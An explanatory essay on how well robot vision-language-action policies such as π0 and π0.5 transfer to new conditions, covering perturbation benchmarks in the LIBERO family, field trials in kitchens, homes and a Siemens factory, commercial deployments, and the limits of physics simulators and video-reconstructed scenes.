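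*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why these scores may mean little. Each task in LIBERO's standard test has the same instruction, visual surroundings, objects and success criterion as in training. Only the starting layout of the objects differs, usually by too little for a person to notice. A policy that has learned one fixed movement for each scene could therefore score almost as well as one that finds the object and works out how to reach it.

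An experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested whether fixed movements still work after a scene changes. The researchers disturbed a run partway through and then replayed the actions from an undisturbed run. With one policy, Cosmos Policy, the replay succeeded at least 99% of the time when the disturbance affected only the lighting or the camera images, but never when the target object had moved. So a tester has to move something, not just change the scene's appearance, to expose a policy that has memorised its movements.

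A policy's score can differ between studies even when the scene is unchanged. The policy π0 scored 94.2% in one of the studies below and 63.8% in another, which used eight of the 40 tasks. A tester who subtracts a score measured under a changed condition from another study's score in the unchanged scene may mistake a difference between the test set-ups for the effect of the change.

### How far the scores fall

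Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven factors, which they divided into 21 components. They generated 14,000 candidate tasks, tried several policies on them, and kept 10,030 as the benchmark. Here are the success rates, in per cent, of four of the ten policies in their first analysis:

| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
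| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Light | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Three policies that look nearly equal in the first row differ enormously in the second, but the table doesn't show that camera position matters more than light in general. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but some swing the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or double its distance. No common unit exists for comparing these movements with a brick pattern on the wall. They also removed tasks that all or most of the policies could solve. This makes the benchmark better at separating policies, but it makes the average score a poor estimate of how policies cope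 with such changes.

In LIBERO-PRO, success rates fell most when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or altered the task. Policies that had scored above 90% dropped almost to zero. The abstract's figure of 0.0% is too sweeping, because π0.5, the successor to π0, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. When they moved the target step by step, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding at about 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 at about 0.4.

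*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is broader. It tests 17 policies under 42 kinds of change, 20 of which happen while the robot is working. These runtime changes lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average, while changes made before the run lowered it by 32. The ranking of the policies also changed. FastWAM succeeded more often than π0.5 in the unchanged scenes (97.8% vs. 93.3%), but less often under runtime changes (70.1% vs. 73.8%).

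Clean scores are useful for ranking policies despite this. Across all 17, the rank correlation between clean scores and scores under changed conditions is 0.93 for runtime changes and 0.77 for changes made before the run, where 1 would mean an identical order. A clean score of 64% still identifies a weak policy. The reversals matter mainly among the leading policies, which a buyer is likely to be choosing between.

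Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example of two such policies in *LIBERO-MOR*. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA each succeeded in 190 of 200 unchanged runs. The researchers applied 22 changes at three strengths, for 13,200 runs per policy, and matched each changed run to an unchanged one with the same task and starting state. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57.38% of the changed runs and AVA-VLA in 49.67%, a gap of 7.71 percentage points.

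About a third of that gap comes from a single change, adding an irrelevant clause to the instruction. AVA-VLA almost never succeeds with such an instruction, while GR00T-N1.7 keeps at least 60% of its clean success rate. Because all 22 changes count equally, this one contributes roughly 2.5 to 3 points to the gap. In a workplace where the robot receives only short fixed commands, the gap would be nearer 5 points. A buyer should weight the result for each condition by how common that condition is at the site, as with the tidying robot at the start, instead of using the benchmark's average.

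The changes tested in LIBERO-MOR may also not account for all of the losses it reports. Even the least harmful of its 22 changes reduced the policies' successes by 22% on average. One policy, TBD-VLA, lost about a third of its successes under the mildest motion blur and no more than that under the strongest. It may be sensitive to any blur, or something besides the blur may have differed between the clean and perturbed runs. Running the perturbation software with its strength set to zero would distinguish these explanations, and this control is easy to add.

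Testing at several strengths is valuable. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its successes under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur. The average, about 30%, would hide that it almost always fails under strong blur. With separate results, someone planning to use the robot could measure the blur at the site and look up the result for the closest strength.

### Why a small change can cause failure

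Memorised movements are the explanation researchers mention most often. In one example, Zhou and colleagues gave a policy the instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a tin of soup, the policy grasped the soup. When they took the bottle away, the hand closed on the air where the bottle had been. The policy could also put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

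These runs are examples, not counts of how often the behaviour occurs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which shares researchers with LIBERO-PRO, describes similar behaviour but adds that this behaviour alone does not establish memorisation. A policy might detect that an object has moved but be unable to produce a movement it was not trained on. The results for the robot's starting pose support this possibility. The object stays in its usual place, yet π0's success rate falls from 94.2% to 6.6%, so finding the object can't be its only difficulty.

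Nor are the policies replaying movements blindly. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black ones, success fell almost to zero. A plausible reading is that the image helps select a learned movement, which then runs much as it did in training. (A black image is also unlike anything in the training data, so it might disrupt a policy that used its cameras well.)

The effect of moving a camera is easier to explain, because the same place in the image then corresponds to a different place on the table. A camera on the robot's wrist should help, because it moves with the hand and keeps the same view of the fingers. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. When they changed the external camera, this version succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the version with both cameras.

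But *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports the opposite result for the same two versions. Under its changes to camera position, the version without the wrist camera averaged 65% and the version with it 15%. This is probably because some of the changes displace the wrist camera or upset its alignment with the external camera, neither of which can affect a policy that uses only the external camera. When an object blocked the external view, the wrist camera helped again, with 66% for the version that had it and 2% for the version that didn't. So a wrist camera protects the robot against a moved external camera, but the robot then depends on the wrist camera being mounted correctly.

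Policies can also ignore the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell nearly to zero, and in the examples they examined, the policy usually fetched the object from the original task. If a scene nearly always comes with the same task in training, a policy can learn to infer the task from the image. Success on reworded instructions is then a bad sign, because the policy would also do the same task if the user asked for something else.

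Instructions do affect OpenVLA-OFT's movements, but not as they would affect a person who understood them. It is one of the two policies in LIBERO-MOR that nearly always fail when somebody adds an irrelevant clause to the original instruction, which could not happen if it ignored language entirely.

The last mechanism is compounding error, in which a small mistake grows as the robot strays further from the demonstrated paths. Demonstrators seldom make mistakes, so a policy that learns from them sees few examples of how to recover. Suppose that at each step a policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of leaving the familiar states, and that it never gets back. It then completes $T$ steps without straying with probability

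$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With an invented $\varepsilon$ of 0.1% per step, a policy would complete a run of 220 steps, the limit in LIBERO-MOR, about 80% of the time. If poor light raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.5%, the policy would succeed only 33% of the time, although it would still choose well in 199 steps out of 200. If it could recover from half of its errors, it would succeed 58% of the time. The same error rate lowers the success rate more on longer tasks, and practice at recovering from errors can help as much as greater accuracy.

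None of these studies measured $\varepsilon$ directly, but one experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* comes close to showing the effect. An obstacle appears in the robot's path, with a clear way round it. In some runs, the researchers froze the camera images for a short time, starting just before the obstacle appeared. Four of the five policies succeeded more often with frozen images than with live ones, and Cosmos Policy's success rate was 50% with frozen images and 9% with live ones. The obstacle was there in both cases, so seeing it seems to have led the policies into bad movements.

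A policy can also be good at nearly everything except recovery. LingBot-VA had the best average under runtime changes, 81.8%, but it succeeded only about 1% of the time when it had to replan after a failure partway through a task, compared with 65% for π0.5.

### Training for the known changes

Newer policies do much better on these tests. Under the runtime changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0 averaged 35.3% and its successor π0.5 averaged 73.8%. OpenVLA kept 56% of its clean success rate, while LingBot-VA, from 2026, kept 83%. At least some of the improvement is probably real, because the developers released these policies before the benchmark appeared and can't have trained them on its particular scenes. But LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus had already published long lists of similar changes by the time the 2026 policies came out, which weakens this evidence.

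Training on such a list raises the score on that list. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful runs with altered cameras, lights, textures, wording and image noise, and with extra objects on the table, then used them to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. None of the training scenes was identical to a test scene, but the camera angles differed from those in the test by only 5 degrees. Under changes to the robot's starting pose, which the training data did not vary, the score rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

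*LIBERO-Pro2.0* later tested both versions on its own changes:

| Test | Without the extra training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 67.9% | 79.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus, camera changes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes before the run | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, camera position only | 14% | 10% |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, changes during the run | 64.3% | 63.8% |

On the second benchmark, the retrained version did no better, even on camera position, where the extra training had helped by 37 points on the first. The two benchmarks move cameras in different ways, which may well be the reason. But a buyer who read "92.8% under camera changes" would expect the policy to cope with a camera that somebody had knocked, and would not know that the result might hold only for the camera movements in the first benchmark. Researchers call this overfitting to a benchmark, and it can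 happen with a robustness benchmark just as it did with LIBERO.

LIBERO-Pro2.0 trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, with five families of change, and then tested it on other tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two-thirds of this gain came from tests with obstacles in the path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Under camera changes, success rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. So a policy can learn to go round an obstacle and apply that to a new task. But the tests used the same five families of change as the training, so the result doesn't show whether the policy had become better at handling other kinds of change. The result also comes from one policy and one training recipe, and broader training may do better.

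A fairer test would exclude whole kinds of change from the training data, as well as tasks. A developer could train on six of LIBERO-Plus's seven factors, test on the seventh, and repeat this for each factor. Until developers do so, readers of a robustness score should check which changes were in the training data and give most weight to the results for the changes that weren't.

### When two conditions change together

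A new site rarely changes only one thing. For the tidying robot, the testers had to guess the combined effect of dim light and new objects by assuming either that the losses add or that the rates multiply:

$$s_{ij} = s_i + s_j - s_0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{s_i\,s_j}{s_0}.$$

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of the 15 possible pairs. With their clean score of 97.1% as $s_0$, the two rules can be compared with what happened:

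| Changes made together | Measured | If losses add | If rates multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object layout and light | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| Background and image noise | 51% | 60% | 63% |
| Background and camera | 38% | 46% | 51% |
| Camera and robot's starting pose | 19% | −1% | 23% |

Multiplying gives a figure that is too high for all 15 pairs. Adding gives one that is too high for seven and too low for eight, including an impossible −1%. Fei and colleagues measure the interaction with a covariance that is negative exactly when multiplying is too optimistic, that is, when $s_{ij}s_0 < s_i s_j$. For 12 of the 15 pairs, they found a difference too large to be explained by chance. This is a reason to prefer the estimate of 35% for the tidying robot to the estimate of 44%, but the true figure could still be below 35%.

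*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports much larger interactions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.6% of the time when the researchers changed the fit between an object and the opening it had to go into, 94.2% when they changed the object's colour, and 12.5% when they changed both. But the other four policies tested also scored between 9% and 13% with both changes, and 12.5% is exactly one of the benchmark's eight test tasks. Five quite different policies would be unlikely to fail so similarly by chance, so the combined changes may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any robot. The human checks described in the paper don't rule this out, because they covered its 1,648 scenes with single changes. Having a human operator attempt the task in each combined scene would show whether it can be done.

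LIBERO-MOR's 22 changes make 231 pairs, so testing one policy on every pair, at 600 runs each, would take 138,600 runs. That is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot, where the tester would have to choose the pairs most likely to occur at the site, such as dim light and a crowded worktop in the evening.

### Changes missing from the list

A perturbation test can only include changes that somebody has thought of, and a policy may be most vulnerable to a change that nobody tested. LIBERO-Plus has no test of timing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* added one, in which the robot's commands take effect after a fixed delay, or the robot acts or replans at an unfamiliar rate. Delays are not unusual in a robot that receives its commands over a wireless network. In the timing test, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded no more than 5% of the time, and the version of OpenVLA-OFT that had scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus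 never succeeded.

The newer list also has gaps. LIBERO-Pro2.0 deliberately leaves out changes in weight, friction and stiffness, so a policy could pass all 42 of its tests and still drop a heavy wet pan. LIBERO-MOR does vary weight and friction, from half to double their usual values, but it doesn't test whether the robot can recover a dropped object. Even combined, the four lists give a tester no particular reason to try a cupboard whose door opens the other way.

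## Moving robots into homes and factories where they were not tested

Several groups have tested complete robots in unfamiliar rooms. Unlike perturbation tests, these trials seldom show which difference in the environment caused a failure, but their results are closer to what a buyer needs to know.

### π0 in a university kitchen

When the company Physical Intelligence released its π0 models to the public, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried one in a kitchen. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes more than 300 trials from 2025. The kitchen was new to the model, and the researchers did no calibration or tuning for it. However, they used DROID, the same robot platform as RoboArena, and this version of π0 had extra training for that platform.

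The testers improvised tasks, rearranged objects, moved cameras and looked for edge cases. They estimated a success rate of 20% to 50% on simple tasks, which impressed them because until recently nobody could download a controller and expect it to do anything sensible in their own laboratory. They stress that the trials are not a comprehensive evaluation. As with Kelo's exploratory sessions, the individual failures are more informative than the failure rate.

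The robot's success sometimes depended on how the instruction was worded. When the testers typed "Close the toilet", the arm wandered about and never closed the lid of a toy toilet. When they typed "Close the white lid of the toilet", it succeeded every time. Given a meaningless string of letters, it picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in the DROID dataset. GRASP Lab advises users to stick to a verb and an object, and to try several phrasings if the first one fails. This is reasonable for a researcher, but a tester who reports only the best phrasing will overestimate how well the robot works for a family that says whatever comes to mind. The test report should give the instructions word for word.

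Results with transparent objects were mixed. Older grasping software often needs an accurate reconstruction of the scene, and clear plastic and glass can make the reconstruction inaccurate. π0 picked up clear plastic bottles using only ordinary colour images, but it never managed to pour from a glass teapot. The glass may not have caused this failure, because a teapot also differs from a bottle in shape and in what the robot has to do with it. When the robot had to put a bottle in a bowl, it grasped the bottle but didn't lift it high enough and hit the bowl. Telling it to lift the bottle higher didn't help.

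The robot also froze mid-task. When asked to open a drawer, it would take hold of the handle and stop. π0 has no memory, so it chooses each movement from the current images alone. GRASP Lab explains that in most of the training images with a hand on a handle, the robot is still, so staying still is the most likely next action. Physical Intelligence suggested adding randomness to its choice of action, so that the robot sometimes pulls. Other pauses come from a software fault. When the model produces an output of the wrong size, the program sends no movement command and tries again. A stationary arm may therefore start moving without warning, which matters more in a home than in a laboratory where everyone knows about the fault.

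The testers also blocked cameras while the robot tried to put a pink object in a bowl, running four trials for each camera arrangement. It succeeded in all four with both cameras clear, in two when they blocked the side camera partway through, and in none with the wrist camera blocked. If blocking a camera had no effect, a gap at least as large as four against none would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and one at least as large as four against two about 43%. These trials are therefore fairly good evidence that the policy needs its wrist camera, but almost no evidence about the side camera.

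In kitchens, some objects are out of view of both cameras. In another test, the robot had to pick up a toy pineapple. It succeeded in 8 of 12 trials when the pineapple was in one of several boxes on the table, in 3 of 12 when it was in a drawer, and in none when it was under a cloth.

### π0.5 in homes absent from its training

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, is meant to work in homes that are not in its training data. The paper *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes the company's own tests. The training data included about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, such as other types of robot and captioned images from the web.

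The company then tested the policy in kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer and put clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. Black and colleagues report that it succeeded consistently. This is stronger evidence than a test in the training room because the homes and objects were new, but it only covers types of robot and task that were used in training.

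The scores are percentages of available points, not success rates. For the dishes, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four items and another for placing it in the sink. Suppose it handles each item correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, and otherwise earns no points for that item. Its average score would be 90%, but it would clear all four items only $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ of the time. For the drawer, a robot that always picked up the item, opened the drawer and then stopped would score 50% without ever finishing the job.

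Black and colleagues also removed some trials that ended early because the robot broke down, time ran out or something else went wrong. That is defensible when comparing two policies, since a faulty motor has nothing to do with either, but a household has to count those trials. For example, a hypothetical robot that completed seven of ten tasks, failed one and broke down during the other two would have a success rate of 88% if the breakdowns were excluded and 70% if they were counted.

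Besides testing in real homes, the company built mock kitchens and bedrooms for controlled comparisons. Black and colleagues report that scores there were representative of scores in the real homes. This is a rare direct comparison of test rooms with the homes they are meant to represent, but it covers only one policy and three homes. If average scores in different homes had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a 95% interval for the average home, based on three homes, would extend about 25 points either way.

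To measure how performance depends on the number of locations in the training data, Black and colleagues trained separate versions of the policy on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct examples for each version, so any improvement should come from the variety of locations rather than the amount of data. They tested every version in mock rooms that were not in the training data, on the three tasks above and on making a bed. Average scores generally rose with the number of locations.

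They also trained a control version on data from the test rooms themselves, and it scored about the same as the version trained on data from 104 other locations. Taken at face value, this result means that training a policy in the customer's own rooms would add little once it has been trained in about a hundred others.

However, the experiment can't establish that the two are equal, because the standard evaluation used only 40 trials per policy. If we assume that scores in single trials had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Matching the control also doesn't mean that the robot is good enough, because both versions may fail at the same things. π0.5 had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard for the robot to open, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer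 several times while putting things away.

In a separate test, the robot had to pick out a named item from a group of five. As the number of training locations grew, it improved faster on object categories it had seen in training, such as tongs and scissors, than on new ones, such as a funnel and safety goggles.

In RoboDojo's physical tests, which Physical Intelligence did not run, π0.5 completed only 12.8% of its trials. The two results are compatible because the tasks, robots and scoring all differed. But a buyer who needs a robot for tasks unlike either set can't infer much from either score.

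### Adapting a policy to one site

Many users can't run a published policy without changing it. In *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment*, a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, Skrodelis (2026) moved π0.5 to a UR5e, a common industrial arm, to pick up objects from a table and put them elsewhere. The model did not work without further training. Skrodelis changed the configuration several times, fine-tuned the model on a small set of demonstrations and tested it on the robot. Skrodelis got a working policy only after 87 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. The results also depended on the number and choice of demonstrations.

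Choosing among many checkpoints can make a policy look better than it is. In a constructed example, suppose that all 87 succeed exactly half the time, and that a tester gives each one ten trials and keeps the best. The chance that a given checkpoint succeeds in at least eight trials is 5.5%, so the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-0.055)^{87}\approx 99\%.$$

The tester would almost certainly have a policy that scored 80% or more, but that policy would still fail half the time. Real checkpoints differ in quality, so some of the top scorer's lead usually reflects a better policy. Testers can avoid an inflated score by choosing a checkpoint first and then measuring its success rate in new trials.

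Adapting a policy to a factory can take many more rounds of this work. At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a team adapted π0.5 to one packaging task. The robot has to take a transparent bag of accessories from a cluttered pile and insert it into the space left in a cardboard package, with the bag and its contents low enough for the package to close. The bag is awkward to handle because its contents can shift while the robot is holding it.

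The team recorded demonstrations in the factory, sorted through them, fine-tuned the policy and tested it. They then studied its failures, recorded demonstrations of how to recover from them, and repeated the process. The recovery demonstrations address compounding error. By the end, the team had 2,535 recordings, or about ten hours of data, for one task in one factory.

Each round of fine-tuning produces a different policy, and therefore a new robot configuration. Physical Intelligence tested the original π0.5 in homes, so those tests don't cover the version in Erlangen. Tests of an early version in Erlangen don't fully cover a later one either, because training on new examples can make a policy worse at things it used to do well. The team has to test again after the last round, including on cases that already worked.

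The recovery demonstrations also limit what later tests can measure. Suppose the robot often fails when a corner of the bag catches on the cardboard. Once the team has recorded twenty ways of freeing that corner, a test with caught corners measures whether the demonstrations worked rather than how the robot handles an unfamiliar problem. To find failures nobody has seen yet, the team would need new trials during ordinary production, with bags and boxes as they arrive.

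For the factory's owner, site adaptation has the same advantage as the old fenced cell, because the robot is tested where it will work. That test is much less useful to a second factory, which has its own boxes, lighting and demonstrations and so will end up with its own version of the policy. Adaptation therefore creates the one-off problem again, since ten factories that all "use π0.5" could be running ten different policies, each tested at a single site.

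A supplier could still collect evidence that applies to new factories by testing its procedure for adapting the robot to each site. After ten factories, it would know how many hours of demonstrations each one took and what success rate the robot reached there. An eleventh customer could use those results to estimate what to expect in its own factory. This works only if the supplier follows roughly the same procedure everywhere and also reports the factories where it gave up.

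### Where robots work commercially

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks for the research institute Epoch AI. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. They placed the tasks in five stages as of February 2026:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking and placing varied items; underwater inspection |
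| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

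All three navigation tasks are in the top two rows. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates small errors, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Self-driving cars, which they don't grade, are already in widespread use. Even so, most robots that move around buildings work in fixed places that somebody has already mapped.

Picking and placing is the only manipulation task robots do in production, and they rely heavily on the warehouse's staff and layout. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to each container. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows a wide variety of items in an area without people, and signals for help when it can't handle one.

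Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe in detail how Amazon arranges such a site. Their robot puts items into fabric shelves with elastic bands across the front, and it has done so more than 500,000 times in one large warehouse. The warehouse holds over a million different products, so the robot can't rely on knowing an item in advance. Amazon controls almost everything else:

1. A person takes each item from a plastic tote, checks it for damage, keeps out ineligible items such as liquids, and lays it on the conveyor with its shortest side upright. One person feeds three robots.
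2. Each robot has a rack holding up to 32 waiting items. The software compares them with the spaces it expects to be able to make on the shelves and picks promising matches.
3. A separate machine turns the item to the right angle. Another opens the elastic bands.
4. The robot makes space with a thin aluminium plank and feeds the item in with small conveyor belts built into its gripper.

The person and the rack both change $q(x)$, the mix of conditions that the robot meets, because the person removes unsuitable items and the rack lets the software avoid difficult combinations of item and shelf. The robot's success rate therefore applies to attempts that its own software partly selected. A warehouse that bought only the arm, and handed it items in whatever order they arrived, would give it a harder mix. Amazon designed the system to stow 80% of items, at 300 an hour, and people handle the rest.

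Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such warehouse robots at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that handles 300 items an hour for 20 hours a day would fail 60 times a day at 99% reliability and six times at 99.9%, so staff would spend much more time dealing with failures at the lower rate.

Other deployments also keep the job narrow. DYNA Robotics' machine at a commercial laundry folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% of them passed a quality check. Although the towels came from ten clients, the robot worked at only one site, and the results don't show how well it would handle a family's mixed washing. Loki Robotics claims more than six months of eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in offices, but says that many unusual cases needed a remote operator. A buyer would need to know how often, because a robot that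 gets help whenever it fails may finish nearly every shift, however often it fails.

A newer trial took place at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid from the British company Humanoid moved totes for more than eight hours, at 60 moves an hour, with a pick-and-place success rate above 90%. If each move was one attempt and the rate was only just above 90%, nearly 48 of the 480 moves made in eight hours failed. In a press release, Siemens (2026) calls the trial a landmark and refers to both "testing" and "deploying" the robot. "Testing" fits the published figures better, because one shift is weak evidence of how the robot would perform over the following month. The figures come from the companies involved, as do many of those in Epoch AI's review.

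### Will broader training make test results carry over?

Physical Intelligence is betting that a policy trained on sufficiently varied data will work in places that were not in that data. If that's right, scores in new rooms should keep rising as training covers more rooms, and extra training at the customer's site should become unnecessary. Tests in one set of unfamiliar homes would then predict reasonably well how the robot behaves in others.

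On the other view, useful robots will still need engineers to adapt them to each site and arrange the site around them. Machine Design's *Flexible Robots, Messy Worlds* describes Siemens as choosing a few tightly defined uses over general-purpose intelligence, because a narrower scope makes training more effective and the result more reliable. The work is still labour-intensive. If this view is right, the most reliable robots will be at the most carefully arranged sites, and test results from one site will remain a poor guide to how robots perform at the next.

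The best evidence for broader training, the experiment with 104 locations, comes from the company that makes the policy. Rivière and Denain also report that Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and that DYNA's robot has folded laundry in an office lobby and a car park. The University of Pennsylvania's trials offer modest independent support. π0 did sensible things in a new kitchen without any preparation, but sensible movements often didn't complete the task.

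Physical Intelligence's success at the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult household challenges, is evidence that more demonstrations can teach a robot harder tasks, but not that its skills work elsewhere. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of the challenges says he expected tasks such as turning a key to need a sense of touch. The company managed them with cameras alone, and he admits that he "wildly underestimated" what was possible. But an operator has to demonstrate a task hundreds of times, and Rivière and Denain give an average reliability of around 52% across the challenges. They found no demonstration of the robot working with other locks or doors.

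The commercial record so far supports site engineering. Every manipulation robot that Rivière and Denain classify as in production works at an arranged site, and they advise readers not to assume that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does. But this record has its own bias, because companies start with the easiest sites and many of today's deployments began before the broadest policies existed. It is therefore better evidence about what has worked so far than about what will be necessary in five years.

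Both views could be right, because broad training can provide a better starting point even if a factory still needs its own demonstrations to raise the success rate from 80% to 99%. The Toyota Research Institute compared policies trained broadly and then fine-tuned for particular tasks with policies trained on only one task. In about 1,800 physical trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained policies matched or beat the others on nearly all tasks. Suppliers could show whether the need for on-site demonstrations is disappearing by publishing how many hours of on-site data each new model takes to reach a fixed success rate on a similar job. If the figure fell from ten hours to one and then to none, the case for broader training would be very strong.

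Better average performance would not by itself make a robot's test results hold in new environments. For example, one hypothetical robot might succeed 60% of the time in every home, while another succeeds 50%, 90%, 100% and 100% of the time in four homes, an average of 85%. The second robot does better in three of the four homes, but testing the first in any one home predicts its success rate in the others much more accurately.

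Very high averages do force the homes to agree. If success rates in different homes average $\mu$, their standard deviation $\tau$ can be no larger than

$$\tau_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

The standard deviation of scores between rooms can be as high as 36 percentage points when the average is 85%, but only 10 points when the average is 99%. Broader training could therefore make tests predictive by making robots almost perfect. Until then, Physical Intelligence's experiment would be more useful to buyers if the company also reported how much scores varied between rooms as the number of training locations grew. That would require more than a handful of test rooms, with enough trials in each to separate real differences from chance.

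## Testing in simulators and learned world models

Testing a robot in enough kitchens takes a lot of work, because somebody has to take it to each one. In a simulator, a tester can run thousands of trials overnight, restore every scene exactly and avoid damaging real objects. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a robot's behaviour in a simulator and on hardware. A simulated success rate is only a prediction of the hardware result, so testers have to check how accurate it is.

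Three kinds of tool are in use, and they go wrong in different ways:

| Tool | Source of the camera images | What determines how objects move | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics simulator | Computer graphics of a scene that engineers built | Equations of motion | Wrong friction or contact, unrealistic images |
| Reconstructed scene | Video of a real place | Equations of motion | Guessed weights and hidden surfaces |
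| World model | A neural network trained on video | The same network | Invented objects and outcomes |

### Physics simulators

A physics simulator stores the position, speed and shape of every object and moves time forward in small steps. At each step, it calculates the force $F$ on an object of mass $m$, then updates the object's velocity $v$ and position $x$:

$$v_{t+\Delta t}=v_t+\frac{F_t}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+v_{t+\Delta t}\,\Delta t.$$

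This works well for an arm moving through empty space, but contact is harder to simulate because forces change abruptly when two surfaces meet. With 5-millisecond steps, a spoon falling at 1 metre per second moves 5 mm per step, so it can pass through a 2 mm tray before the program detects a collision. X2Real, a simulated benchmark from the company X Square Robot, reduces this problem by also checking for collisions along the path between steps, according to the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026).

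Simulators also replace detailed shapes with simpler ones when they calculate contact. If a mug is replaced with a single solid shape, its hollow is filled in, and a simulated robot can't put a spoon inside. X2Real splits such objects into several solid pieces to keep the hollow.

Small errors in a simulator's friction values can turn success into failure. Suppose a gripper presses on both sides of a half-kilogram glass with a force of 6 newtons. Friction can hold up to $2\times\mu\times 6$ newtons, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The glass weighs 4.9 newtons, so it slips if $\mu$ is below about 0.41. If the simulator uses 0.5 but the real glass is wet and has a coefficient of 0.3, the robot will drop the glass every time in the kitchen, even though it succeeded every time in simulation.

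Deformable objects are even harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but describing a towel takes the positions of hundreds of points, and the way it folds depends on its stiffness and on friction between its own layers. Most comparisons between simulators and hardware therefore use rigid objects, and good agreement on those is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate for cloth.

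Engineers can measure some of the missing values. For X2Real, they recorded the movements of a real two-armed robot, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted two control settings until the simulated hands followed the real ones to within millimetres. But the settings that best reproduce an arm's path may not be the best ones for simulating how it handles objects, according to the X2Real report.

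### Scenes reconstructed from video

A tester who cares about one particular kitchen can build the simulation from a video of it. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

1. The user films the room for two to five minutes, with a printed board of known size in view to set the scale.
2. Software works out where the camera was in each frame. It then fits a cloud of coloured, partly transparent discs, called Gaussian splats, until pictures of the cloud match the video.
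3. The software extracts a solid surface from the discs. A physics simulator uses this surface to calculate contact, while the discs supply the robot's camera images.
4. A generative model turns photographs of each object into a 3D model, including the sides that the photographs don't show.
5. The user places the robot and the objects in the scene and defines success.

This takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and usually less than an hour in total. The robot itself needs scanning only once.

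A video shows what a kitchen looks like, but not how heavy the pans are or how slippery the worktop is. In PolaRiS, the user estimates each object's mass, and the contact settings are the simulator's defaults. The shape of an object's hidden side is also a guess, which matters if the robot has to grasp the object there.

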